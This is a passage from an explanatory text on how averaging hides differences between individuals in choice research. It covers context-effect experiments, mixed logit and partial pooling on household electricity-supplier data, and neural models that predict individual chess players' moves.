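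Hutchinson and colleagues describe diagnostic statistics and latent class models (mixtures like those fitted to choices between gambles) that can sometimes rule this explanation out. When they can't, the theory is in doubt if it assumes that everyone follows the same principle apart from random error. Identifying the groups doesn't fix the theory, because it doesn't explain why they differ.

Shi Xian Liew, Piers Howe and Daniel Little looked for such groups in *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects* (2016). In one experiment, participants read how strongly two eyewitnesses had testified against each of three suspects and then chose the likely culprit. In the test of the compromise effect, one suspect had middling testimony from both witnesses. On average, participants chose the three suspects about equally often, so the effect seemed to be absent.

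Liew and colleagues then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of choice, and found six clusters. As Richard Morey explains in the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*, one cluster showed a strong compromise effect, another favoured one of the extreme suspects, and the other four favoured the opposite extreme. None of the clusters resembled the average. The number of clusters depends partly on the method, but even a rough division shows that a flat average doesn't mean people were indifferent between the suspects.

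### Measuring the effects person by person

Many recent experiments put the same two options into two different sets of three. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, give an example with cars:

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | 35 | Both sets |
| B | $20,000 | 30 | Both sets |
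| C | $30,000 | 40 | Set 1 |
| D | $15,000 | 25 | Set 2 |

A is the compromise in set 1, and B is the compromise in set 2. The researcher counts only the choices of A or B, calculates the fraction that went to the compromise in each set, and averages the two fractions. Someone who satisfies IIA chooses A over B in the same proportion p in both sets, so their fractions are p and 1 − p, which average 50% whatever their tastes. Stable differences in taste therefore can't create an effect if the researcher calculates this score for each person before averaging across people.

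A population's shares can suggest a similarity effect even when no individual shows one. Suppose half of the buyers want an economical car and divide evenly between A and C, while the other half want a cheap car and divide evenly between B and D. When only one of a group's two favourites is available, everyone in the group takes it. In set 1, which contains A, B and C, A gets a quarter of the choices and B gets half. B, which does not resemble C, therefore gets two thirds of the choices between A and B. In set 2, which contains A, B and D, A gets two thirds of those choices. The population seems to show a strong similarity effect, but every individual scores exactly 50%.

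Even one person's data can mislead if the researcher adds up the choices from both sets before dividing. Take someone who satisfies IIA, likes A and C equally, and likes each of them three times as much as B or D. Out of 70 choices in each set, they would choose A 30 times and B 10 times in set 1, and A 42 times and B 14 times in set 2. The dissimilar car gets 10 + 42 = 52 of the 96 choices of A or B, or 54%, which looks like a similarity effect. Dividing within each set first gives 25% and 75%, which average to the correct 50%.

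Katsimpokis and colleagues found that researchers often added up the choices in this way. They reanalysed five experiments, with 738 participants in total, that had tested all three effects on the same people, and gave the two sets equal weight. The table shows 95% intervals for the average score in each experiment. An interval entirely above 50% indicates an effect.

| Experiment | Attraction | Compromise | Similarity |
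|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (2014) | 59.9–65.9% | 53.8–63.1% | 49.0–58.7% |
| Consumer products (2016, Liew and colleagues) | 58.2–64.4% | 50.1–57.9% | 47.7–55.4% |
| Consumer products (2019) | 49.9–54.6% | 48.0–52.5% | 46.6–51.4% |
| Murder suspects (2014) | 53.8–61.7% | 49.7–59.5% | 47.5–56.2% |
| Largest rectangle (2015) | 50.6–55.6% | 48.1–56.4% | 50.8–58.2% |

The attraction effect appears in four of the five experiments, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one. When choices were added up across sets, the similarity effect appeared in three. The compromise results depend on the test used, because another standard test gives the opposite result for both the 2016 products and the murder suspects. A stricter comparison measured how much better the data fitted an effect than no effect. It found at least moderate evidence for an effect in only four of the fifteen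 cases, three for attraction and one for compromise.

An average score near 50% can hide opposite effects in different people. In the 2016 product experiment, with 134 participants, the average similarity effect was close to zero. But people's similarity and compromise scores correlated at about −0.77, so people with a stronger compromise effect tended to show a weaker or reversed similarity effect. The correlation was negative in all five experiments, though in two it was weak enough to be compatible with zero. Attraction and compromise tended to occur in the same people. A theory that explains how one typical person shows all three effects may therefore describe very few people.

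### Designs that can detect a real effect

Regularity gives a test that works even on pooled data. Suppose that decoy C resembles A but is worse, and decoy D resembles B but is worse. Regularity then requires

$$s(A \mid A,B,C) + s(B \mid A,B,D) \le s(A \mid A,B) + s(B \mid A,B) = 1.$$

The target's share of all choices, including those that go to the decoys, can therefore average at most 50% over the two sets. Testing this limit doesn't require observing choices from the original pair. Averaging across people preserves regularity, so a higher figure means that at least some people are influenced by the decoys.

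Katsimpokis and colleagues applied this test to four of the experiments and still found an attraction effect in three. In the 2014 product experiment, the target's average share was about 61%. A person who satisfies regularity can't average more than 50%, and nobody can average more than 100%, so at least 22% of the participants must have violated regularity. If the average were 57.8%, the bottom of the 95% interval, the minimum would be 16%. The effect was absent from the rectangle task, which casts some doubt on how far it extends to perception. Under the same test, a reported "repulsion effect", the reverse of attraction, disappeared from an earlier perceptual experiment.

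Published evidence as a whole is weaker on this stricter measure. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed the target's share relative to its competitor, but that attraction and compromise only weakly raised its share of all choices. Much of the literature therefore reports violations of IIA, which a mixture of people who each choose consistently might also produce, and fewer violations of regularity.

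Researchers can also use the regularity test in large experiments where each person chooses only once. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) varied how much effort people needed to consider the options. It found an attraction effect and a failure of random utility only when the effort was intermediate. A model in which people have different tastes and consider a random selection of the options could explain the choices at that level. In such a model, adding an option can raise another's share by changing which options people consider, even if everyone picks the one they like best among those.

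Researchers need many choices from each person to learn who shows an effect. *Stochastic Choice Theory* notes that people often reverse their own choices, whether minutes or days later. Researchers should also start with options that each person likes about equally, since someone who always takes A can't choose it more often when a decoy is added. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* adjusted the prizes in its gambles for each participant to make them about equally attractive. The compromise effect was still stronger when the target was a 75% chance of about €10 than when it was a 65% chance of about €15. The adjustment may partly explain this difference, because the researchers set the prize for one extreme gamble relative to another prize that was itself an estimate.

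The choice of options can also limit what an experiment reveals. The meta-analysis found that context effects depend on how the options' attributes are arranged, and that nearly all studies use one particular arrangement. In a 2020 experiment, Dumbalska and colleagues instead used 32 choice problems whose options varied widely in their attributes. Cavagnaro, Pettit and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying context effect sweet spots*, developed a way to test hypotheses against these data person by person. They translate a hypothesis, such as that a certain decoy makes someone prefer the target, into limits on how likely that person is to choose the target in each problem. The test can then compare several hypotheses for each participant, including that the decoy has no effect on them.

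## Households choosing an electricity supplier

Around 2000, several American states let households choose which company sold them electricity. A new supplier needs to know more than the average household's tastes, because an offer that most households dislike may still attract a large minority. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) used a survey of 361 households to estimate how tastes vary across the population and what each household in the sample wants.

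Each household saw up to 12 sets of four hypothetical suppliers and picked one supplier from each set, which gave 4,308 choices in total. The suppliers differed in three ways:

- **Price:** either a fixed price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a time-of-day rate (11 cents from 8am to 8pm and 5 cents at night), or a seasonal rate (10 cents in summer, 8 in winter and 6 in spring and autumn).
- **Contract:** from no contract to one of several years, during which the supplier guarantees its prices and the household pays a penalty for leaving.
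- **Company:** the local utility, another well-known company, or an unfamiliar one.

The time-of-day and seasonal prices were the same whenever they appeared. According to the R Project's documentation for the data, all prices covered only the electricity, not its delivery.

### One set of tastes for everybody

A single-taste logit model calculates a supplier's utility by multiplying each attribute by a coefficient that is the same for every household and adding up the results. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the attribute's value in money. In Revelt and Train's best-fitting model, the average coefficient is −0.21 for each year of contract length and −0.88 for each cent per kWh. The average household would therefore pay about 0.24 cents more per kWh for a contract one year shorter.

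In a single-taste model, every household dislikes long contracts equally. When Revelt and Train let tastes vary, the contract coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.39, which implies that it is positive for about 29% of households. These households like long contracts, presumably as insurance against price rises. A supplier that relied on the average would discount a five-year contract by 1.2 cents, although these households would pay extra for it.

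Suppose one supplier offers a five-year contract and an otherwise identical rival offers none. A household with average tastes would choose the long contract 26% of the time, but averaging over the estimated distribution of tastes gives a share of 34%. A logit model that assumes every household has the same tastes could match the 34% with a weaker estimated dislike of contracts, but it would then give every household a 34% chance of choosing the long contract next time, whatever it chose before. If tastes vary as estimated, a household that chose the long contract once has a 58% chance of choosing it again, while one that refused it has a 21% chance of choosing it next time.

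In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene (2014) fitted both kinds of model to simulated data in which 400 shoppers, of three types, each made eight choices between shoes. Letting tastes vary raised the typical probability the model gave to the observed choices only from 27.3% to 28.5%, and part of this gain came from also letting tastes depend on age. But small gains add up over 3,200 choices, so the overall improvement was far too large to be due to chance.

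### Fitting a distribution of tastes

Mixed logit gives each household its own coefficients, which stay the same across its choices, and describes how they vary between households with a distribution g. As in a finite mixture model, we multiply the probabilities of a household's separate choices and average the product over the tastes it might have, but with a continuous range of coefficients β instead of a few types:

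$$P(y_i) = \int \left[\prod_t \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_{i,y_{it},t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \cdot x_{ijt}}}\right] g(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta.$$

Here x_ijt lists the attributes of supplier j in household i's t-th choice, y_it is the supplier the household picked, and θ contains the parameters of the population distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of each taste.

The integral has no exact formula, so Revelt and Train approximated it by simulation:

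1. Start with a guess at θ and draw many possible sets of coefficients from the resulting distribution.
2. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of every choice the household made, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Average the products over all the draws to approximate P(y_i).
4. Do the same for every household, and adjust θ until the product of all the households' probabilities is as large as possible.

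They used Halton sequences, which cover the range of tastes more evenly than random draws and so reduce simulation error. They also kept the price coefficient the same for everyone, partly because mixed logit models tend to be unstable when every coefficient varies.

The average household would pay about 2.5 cents more per kWh for the local utility, and about 1.8 cents more for a well-known company, than for an unfamiliar one. Greene calculates that only about 10% of households prefer an unfamiliar company to the local utility. Revelt and Train point out that only 1% of Californian households had left their local utility after two years of open competition, which fits these estimates. But households that never looked at a rival's offer would also have stayed, so this is weak evidence for the estimates.

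### What the approximation theorem guarantees

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit model can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes, under fairly mild conditions:

- Utility is a bounded, continuous function of the options' attributes and the person's characteristics, all of which lie within limited ranges.
- Choice sets have a maximum size, and the options in them are distinguishable.
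- Ties for the best option have zero probability.
- The distribution of tastes doesn't depend on which options are available, and people with similar observed characteristics have similar distributions of tastes.

The proof closely approximates each person's utility function with a polynomial in the attributes, whose coefficients become that person's tastes. Multiplying these coefficients by a large number makes the random part of the logit model negligible, so each person almost always chooses the option they like best. Averaging over people then reproduces the population's choice shares.

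The theorem does not specify how many polynomial terms a researcher needs or which distribution of tastes to use. McFadden and Train also warn that the data may not identify the model's parameters.

The polynomial terms are essential. Revelt and Train's models have only a linear term for contract length, so each extra year adds the same amount β to a household's utility. Suppose that every household actually prefers a two-year contract to either no contract or a four-year one. For a household with coefficient β, the linear model gives the two-year contract a probability of

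$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{1+e^{2\beta}+e^{4\beta}} = \frac{1}{e^{-2\beta}+1+e^{2\beta}} \le \frac{1}{3}.$$

No distribution of β can raise the average predicted probability of choosing the two-year contract above a third, even if nearly every household would choose it. Adding a term for the square of the contract length solves this problem.

Mixed logit is still a random utility model, so it can't reproduce the attraction effect. As with the snacks, it can also match the shares but have the wrong distribution of tastes.

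### From the population to one household

Once we have estimated the population distribution, Bayes' rule combines it with a household's choices:

$$h(\beta \mid y_i) = \frac{P(y_i \mid \beta)\, g(\beta \mid \theta)}{P(y_i)}.$$

Coefficients get more weight the more probable they make the household's choices. We can reuse the simulated draws and average them, weighting each by the product of probabilities from step 2.

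In the five-year contract example, our best estimate of a household's contract coefficient before it has made any choices is the population average, −0.21. The estimate rises to +0.10 if the household chooses the long contract once, and falls to −0.37 if it refuses once. The change is larger after an acceptance because refusals are more common.

Revelt and Train give estimates for the first three households in their data, based on all but each household's last choice. The table shows these estimates converted into cents per kWh.

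| | Average | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more year of contract | −0.24 | +0.22 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Value of local utility over unfamiliar company | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of well-known over unfamiliar company | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed price as good as the time-of-day rate | 10.4 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Fixed price as good as the seasonal rate | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

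The local utility could keep household 1 by offering a long contract with time-of-day or seasonal rates. A well-known rival could win household 3 with a fixed price and no commitment. Household 2 has no distinctive tastes and will probably choose the supplier with the lowest fixed price.

Greene warns that such a figure is, strictly, the average coefficient among all households that would have made the same choices, not an estimate of the household's own coefficient. Two households that gave identical answers to the same questions get identical estimates, even if their tastes differ in ways the questions didn't reveal.

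### The arithmetic of partial pooling

Combining a household's choices with the population distribution is a form of partial pooling. A simpler case shows how much weight the household's own choices should get. Suppose that a taste varies across households with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each choice measures a household's taste with a typical error of 2. The average of n measurements has a typical error of 2/√n, while using the population mean as the estimate gives a typical error of 0.5, however many choices the household makes. The two errors are equal at n = 16, so the household's own average becomes the better estimate only after 16 choices.

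We can do better than either by giving the person's own average a weight w and the population mean a weight 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

$$w^2\,\frac{2^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,0.5^2,$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 2^2/n} = \frac{n}{n+16}.$$

| Choices | Weight on own data | Error of population mean | Error of own average | Error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
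| 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The combined estimate has the smallest error in every row. Its advantage is greatest around 16 choices, where the population mean and the person's own average are equally good. It is little better than the population mean when there are very few choices, and little better than the person's own average when there are hundreds.

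The 16 in the formula is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of tastes, and it is smaller when choices are more informative. Revelt and Train simulated customers with known tastes and compared their estimates with those tastes. The average error was 0.80 with no data on the customer's choices. It fell to 0.72 after one choice, 0.44 after 10, 0.35 after 20 and 0.24 after 50. The formula with 5 in place of 16 gives almost the same errors after 1, 10, 20 and 50 choices: 0.73, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.24.

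In the electricity survey, the households' estimated contract coefficients have about 70% of the variance that Revelt and Train estimate for the population. In the simple model, this percentage equals the weight on a household's own data. A weight of 70% after 11 choices again implies a figure of about 5.

A chart of partially pooled estimates makes people look more alike than they are. After four choices in the table above, the partially pooled estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for the true tastes. The separate averages exaggerate the differences, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The estimated population distribution is a better measure of how much tastes vary than the spread of either set of individual estimates.

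The combined estimate is also better only on average, and it is worse for people with unusual tastes. Someone whose taste is 1.5 above the mean, or three standard deviations, will typically get an estimate only 0.3 above it after four choices. Even after 16 choices, a person's own average is more accurate for anyone more than 0.87 from the mean, which is about 8% of people if tastes are normally distributed.

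### Estimating both levels at once

Revelt and Train first estimated the population distribution and then each household's tastes. Hierarchical Bayes estimates both together. It starts with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the population before seeing the data, and then repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Given provisional tastes for every household, draw a new population mean close to their average.
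2. Given the same tastes and the new mean, draw new values for how much tastes vary and how they are correlated.
3. Given this population distribution, draw new tastes for each household, favouring those that fit both its choices and the population.

Each household's estimate is the average of its draws after the early rounds. The first two steps of each round use the households' draws to update the population distribution, and the third uses that distribution to update each household's draw.

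Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, applied classical and Bayesian estimation to the same 361 households. For each attribute, the two sets of household estimates had a correlation of at least 0.975. *Differences between classical and Bayesian estimates for mixed logit models* repeated the comparison on six more data sets and also found broadly similar results, but the two methods agreed less closely on cross-sectional data, where each person makes only one choice. This is expected, because single choices carry little information about how people differ, so the results depend more on the method's assumptions.

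The choice between the methods is therefore mostly practical. Hierarchical Bayes copes better with many correlated tastes and doesn't have to search for the parameters that fit best. Maximum likelihood makes it easier to try distributions other than the normal. Both need care, because the choice of priors in hierarchical Bayes and of simulation draws in maximum likelihood can have a big effect on the estimates, according to a large simulation study in *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Logit Models* (Akinc and Vandebroek, 2017).

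### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Revelt and Train estimated their model without each household's last choice, then tested how well it predicted that choice. Guessing at random among the four suppliers would give the chosen one a probability of 0.25. The model gave it an average probability of 0.35 using the population distribution alone, and 0.50 when it also used the household's earlier choices. Adding those earlier choices raised the probability for 260 of the 361 households, by an average of 0.26, and lowered it for the other 101, by an average of 0.12.

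Some predictions got worse partly because each set of suppliers in the survey was quite different from the others, so the last choice could depend on a trade-off that the household hadn't faced before. Revelt and Train had also dropped attributes that had no significant effect in the population as a whole, but these may have mattered to some households.

Using only a household's average estimated tastes, and ignoring the uncertainty about them, gave a higher figure of about 0.55. But the average probability of the chosen option rewards overconfidence, so this doesn't show that ignoring uncertainty is better. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives it 60% scores 0.52 on average, while one who gives it 100% scores 0.60.

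Huber and Train made the same kind of prediction from average tastes, but allowed the price coefficient to vary and all the tastes to be correlated. The average probability rose to 0.63, and the supplier the model rated most likely was the one the household chose in 72% of cases. In *Exercise 3*, a worked example with the same data, Train and Croissant (2026) also firmly reject the assumption that tastes are uncorrelated. They estimate a correlation of 0.88 between liking the local utility and liking other well-known companies, so many households seem mainly to want to avoid unfamiliar companies.

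These studies compare the population distribution with partially pooled estimates, but neither Revelt and Train nor Huber and Train fitted a separate model to each household. With six coefficients and about a dozen choices per household, many of those fits would fail. For example, if a household chose the local utility every time it was available, increasing the local-utility coefficient in a separate logit model could keep improving the fit without limit.

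In research on risky choice, people often answer many more questions than in studies of electricity choice, and the usual method was to fit a separate model to each person, as *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) notes. In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) used partial pooling instead and report significantly more reliable estimates of individual risk preferences. Reliability alone is not enough, because giving everyone the population mean would produce perfectly stable estimates that contained no information about individuals.

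Predicting new choices is a better test, but the differences it reveals can be surprisingly small. In the example with a measurement error of 2, suppose we try to predict a person's next measurement. The typical errors of the three methods would be:

| Earlier choices | Population mean | Separate estimate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.05 |
| 16 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
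| 64 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

Predictions of a single new measurement would have an error of 2 even if the person's taste were known perfectly. With 64 earlier choices, partial pooling cuts the error in the estimated taste from 0.50 to 0.22, but improves the prediction of a single new measurement by only about 2%. A pooled model may therefore predict single choices almost as well as another model and still describe individuals much worse.

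### Assumed shapes

The accuracy of the population distribution depends on the shape the researcher chooses for it. Revelt and Train tried normal, uniform and triangular distributions for every taste except price, and a fourth version with lognormal distributions for the time-of-day and seasonal rates, which forces everyone to dislike paying them. In all four versions, the estimated share of households that like longer contracts is between 29% and 32%. The estimates differ more at the extremes, which matter to a company that plans to serve a small group of enthusiasts. The share that would pay more than 6 cents extra for the local utility is zero in the uniform model, about 2% in the triangular, 2.5% in the normal and 4% in the fourth version.

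It is also unclear from the data which distribution shape fits best. The version with lognormal distributions fitted best in Revelt and Train's analysis, but a similar version fitted worse than the normal one in Train and Croissant's. Train and Croissant included the last choices and used only 100 draws per household, and either difference might explain the reversal.

Some of the estimated tastes are also hard to believe. Nobody on the time-of-day rate can pay an average of less than 5 or more than 11 cents per kWh. But about 39% of households in the normal model, and about 42% in the lognormal model, value the rate as if their average price would fall outside that range. Some households may dislike variable prices or find it easy to shift their use to the night. Some of the apparent differences in taste may also be differences in how consistently people choose.

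### Taste or consistency?

Suppose a household considers the time-of-day rate as good as a fixed price of 9.5 cents, but chooses more consistently than most, so the random part of its utility is only two thirds of the usual size. Coefficients in a logit model are scaled relative to the random part, so all of this household's coefficients should be 1.5 times the size they would otherwise be. If the model gives every household the same price coefficient, only the household's other coefficients can be larger. The household may then seem to consider the time-of-day rate as bad as a fixed price of about 14.3 cents. This could explain the 14.5-cent figure for household 3, although that household may really dislike the rate.

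*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* addresses an argument by some researchers that much of what looks like variation in taste is variation in consistency. It combines the two in one model. In a simple version, household i's coefficients are

$$\beta_i = s_i\,\beta + \eta_i,$$

where s_i is the household's consistency and η_i is its departure from the average tastes β. If s_i is the same for everyone, this is an ordinary mixed logit model. If η_i is always zero, people have the same tastes and differ only in how erratically they choose.

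Caring more about every attribute has the same effect on the coefficients as choosing more consistently. But choice data can show whether the ratios between coefficients differ from person to person, and differences in consistency alone can't explain that variation.

Huber and Train's estimates, which let the price coefficient vary, can be used to check whether households differ only in consistency. If they did, households with a more negative price coefficient would also have a more negative coefficient for the time-of-day rate and a more positive one for the local utility. The price and time-of-day coefficients do move together, with a correlation of 0.90, but this would also happen if some households cared more about money, since the time-of-day rate is itself a price. The price and local utility coefficients should be negatively correlated, but their correlation is +0.65, so households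 that minded high prices more tended to care less about buying from the local utility. Differences in consistency may contribute to the results, but households must also differ in taste.

### More flexible and larger models

Standard software, such as the package described in *Multinomial Logit Models with Continuous and Discrete Individual Heterogeneity in R* (Sarrias and Daziano), offers many kinds of mixture, but the researcher still has to choose one in advance. *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions* (Bajari, Fox and Ryan, 2007) describes a method that doesn't require choosing the shape of the distribution. The researcher lists many possible types of household, each with fixed coefficients, and calculates every type's choice probabilities. The population's choice shares are a sum of these probabilities, weighted by each type's share of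 the population. Only the weights are unknown, so a linear regression can estimate them, provided they are constrained to be non-negative and add up to 1.

A model with enough types can approximate any distribution of tastes, but the number of types grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten possible values for each of the six coefficients in the electricity survey would give a million types, far more than researchers could distinguish using the choices of 361 households.

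Researchers can also make the utility function more flexible. McFadden and Train mention neural networks as an alternative to polynomials. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* uses partial pooling to fit a version of prospect theory with a more flexible value function for small payoffs. Partial pooling is more useful in flexible models because each person's choices have to determine more parameters.

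Computing time is the main obstacle with large data sets. Variational methods replace the thousands of random draws in hierarchical Bayes with a search for a simple distribution that comes close to the correct one. *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models* (2019) describes them as much faster than sampling, with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

*Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) applies a variational method to 548,647 purchases of pasta in 381 shops. It holds back a fifth of each shop's purchases to compare models whose coefficients vary between shops with models that use the same coefficients everywhere. The average of about 1,440 purchases per shop can reveal a lot about how one shop's customers differ from another's. But the coefficients don't vary between shoppers in the same shop, so disagreement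 between those shoppers can look like weak preferences.

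## Predicting the moves of individual chess players

Chess players leave far more data about their choices than shoppers or survey respondents do. A household in the electricity survey made about a dozen choices, but hundreds of members of Lichess, a free online chess site, have each played more than 20,000 games. At about 40 usable moves per game, that is about 800,000 choices each. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and that the records contain every position, every move and the time it took. The records also include each player's rating, a measure of skill based on results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

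### One model for each rating band

McIlroy-Young's team used these records to build Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a person will play rather than which move is best. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. The network scores every legal move and converts the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. Each version is therefore a pooled model of everyone in its band, but its utility function has millions of parameters instead of a handful.

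The team tested the models on about 500,000 positions from each band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Each version of Maia they compared predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves correctly at its best. This is far better than guessing, since an average position offers 20 or more legal moves.

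Ordinary chess engines did worse. Stockfish, then the computer champion, matched the human player's move 33–41% of the time, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, did so at most 46% of the time. Chess sites usually create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine searches, but this evidently doesn't make the engine err the way people do, since even the weakened versions of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players at or just above the ratings it was trained on. The version for 1900-rated players predicted only 46% of 1100-rated players' moves.

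### The ceiling on a population model

Even a perfect model of a band could not get close to 100% accuracy, so 53% is better than it may sound. Suppose that in some position 60% of the players in a band would choose move A and the rest move B. A model that knows only the position and the band has to predict the same move for all of them, so it can be right at most 60% of the time.

A personal model may be able to do better. If player i chooses move m with probability p_i(m), the highest possible accuracies over N players are

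$$\text{band known: } \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(m), \qquad \text{player known: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_m p_i(m).$$

The second is never lower than the first, because a personal model can always make the band's prediction. How much higher it is depends on the players:

| Players in the band | Ceiling with the band known | Ceiling with the player known |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
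| Half choose A with probability 0.7, half with 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.9, half with 0.3 | 60% | 80% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% |

The players in the second row differ from one another, but knowing who is playing doesn't improve accuracy, because A is a best guess for all of them. A personal model gains accuracy only where a player's favourite move differs from the band's favourite. The gain therefore measures only part of the heterogeneity among players.

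Researchers can't measure these ceilings directly, because after the opening a player hardly ever faces the same position twice, so there is no way to count how often they would repeat a move. Researchers can only build better models and see how far accuracy rises. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several population models on the same 884,049 positions. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, its 2024 successor Maia-2 52.0%, a system called Allie 55.9%, and the paper's own Maia-3 57.1%. At least five percentage points of Maia's error were therefore due to the model rather than to randomness in the players or differences between them.

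Maia-3 also uses the seven previous positions in the game, which improves its predictions substantially. Earlier moves may reveal a player's plan, and perhaps something about the player, so Maia-3 could exceed the maximum accuracy of a model that is given only the position and the player's rating band.

### A separate model for each player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built personal models for 400 Lichess players, each with at least 20,000 games. They made each model by further training (fine-tuning) a copy of Maia on one player's games. The personal models predicted 4–5 percentage points more of their players' moves than the best version of Maia for each player. Maia's accuracy falls by about the same amount when the version for 1900-rated players is used to predict the moves of 1100-rated players. The researchers had expected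 that individual players would not differ clearly enough for fine-tuning to help much.

The gain depended on how many games a player had played:

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, or roughly 40,000 moves, the personal model was less accurate than the population model. That would be plenty of data for estimating six coefficients, but the network has about ten million parameters and probably fitted chance patterns in the player's games. Accuracy was still rising at 40,000 games, so the personal models might have improved further with more data.

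The personal models were still ahead by the fifteenth move of each side, when only 0.02% of test positions had occurred in the player's training games, so memorised openings don't explain the result. The personal models also did worse than Maia at predicting other people's moves, so the extra training didn't simply make Maia better at chess in general.

The models could also identify players. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the researchers ran every personal model on them and picked the one with the most correct predictions. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough to identify the player because 100 games contain about 4,000 moves to predict. If a player's own model is right 55% of the time and another player's model 50%, the first makes about 200 more correct predictions, while chance would typically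 change the difference by only about 45.

Identification was just as accurate, at 98.9%, when it used only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. A population model treats a rare mistake as an accident that could happen to anyone in the rating band, but many of these mistakes must be habits of particular players. A coach could use a personal model to find those habits.

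Fitting a separate network to each player takes a lot of computing time. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) reduced this in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* by training one network for 47,864 players. The network has a set of shared adjustments, and each player has a list of 256 numbers, called a style vector, that determines how to combine them. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of separate fine-tuning, using about 1% of the computing time. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 69% between players, and the average rose from 54.4% without style vectors to 59.0% with them. Part of this gain may reflect skill rather than style, because the network without style vectors had no information about players' ratings.

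Omi and colleagues also split the games of 50 players into separate parts and learned a style vector from each part. Vectors from the same player were much more alike than vectors from different players, which is good evidence that players' styles differ in stable ways. They then merged the games of two players and learned a single vector from the combined data. This vector was close to the average of the two players' own vectors, so the model had learned a blend of their styles that matched neither player.

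### Skill levels and similar players

Maia's nine versions were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically between neighbouring bands. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one network, which represents each of eleven rating bands by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The embeddings for the player's and opponent's bands affect which features of the position the network uses. All bands share the other parameters, so training on one band's games can improve predictions for another.

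Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games. It predicted an average of 53.25% of moves across three groups of players, compared with 51.39% for the best single version of Maia. But this comparison slightly understates Maia's accuracy, because Maia has different versions to suit different players. Choosing the best of the three versions they report for each group raises Maia's average to 52.4% and reduces Maia-2's lead from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8.

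The improvement in consistency was larger. We expect players to find the correct move more often as they get better. The probability Maia assigned to the correct move rose steadily from one rating band to the next in only 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

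Maia-2 still treats everyone in a band alike, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have the 5,000 games needed for fine-tuning, which would take about 1,000 hours to play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, therefore developed Maia4All, which starts from what similar players do:

1. They choose 100 very active players from each of the eleven bands as prototypes, and give each prototype an individual embedding. They then train Maia-2 further on these players' games, adjusting both the embeddings and the rest of the network.
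2. They train a second network to recognise which prototype played a given set of moves. With about 20 games, it is right 89% of the time.
3. For a new player, the second network finds the most similar prototypes. A weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's provisional embedding.
4. They adjust this embedding to fit the new player's own games and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

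This resembles partial pooling, except that it combines the new player's data with data from similar players instead of the whole population. The table shows how much each part contributes when only 20 of the new player's games are available. Each row adds one change to the row above.

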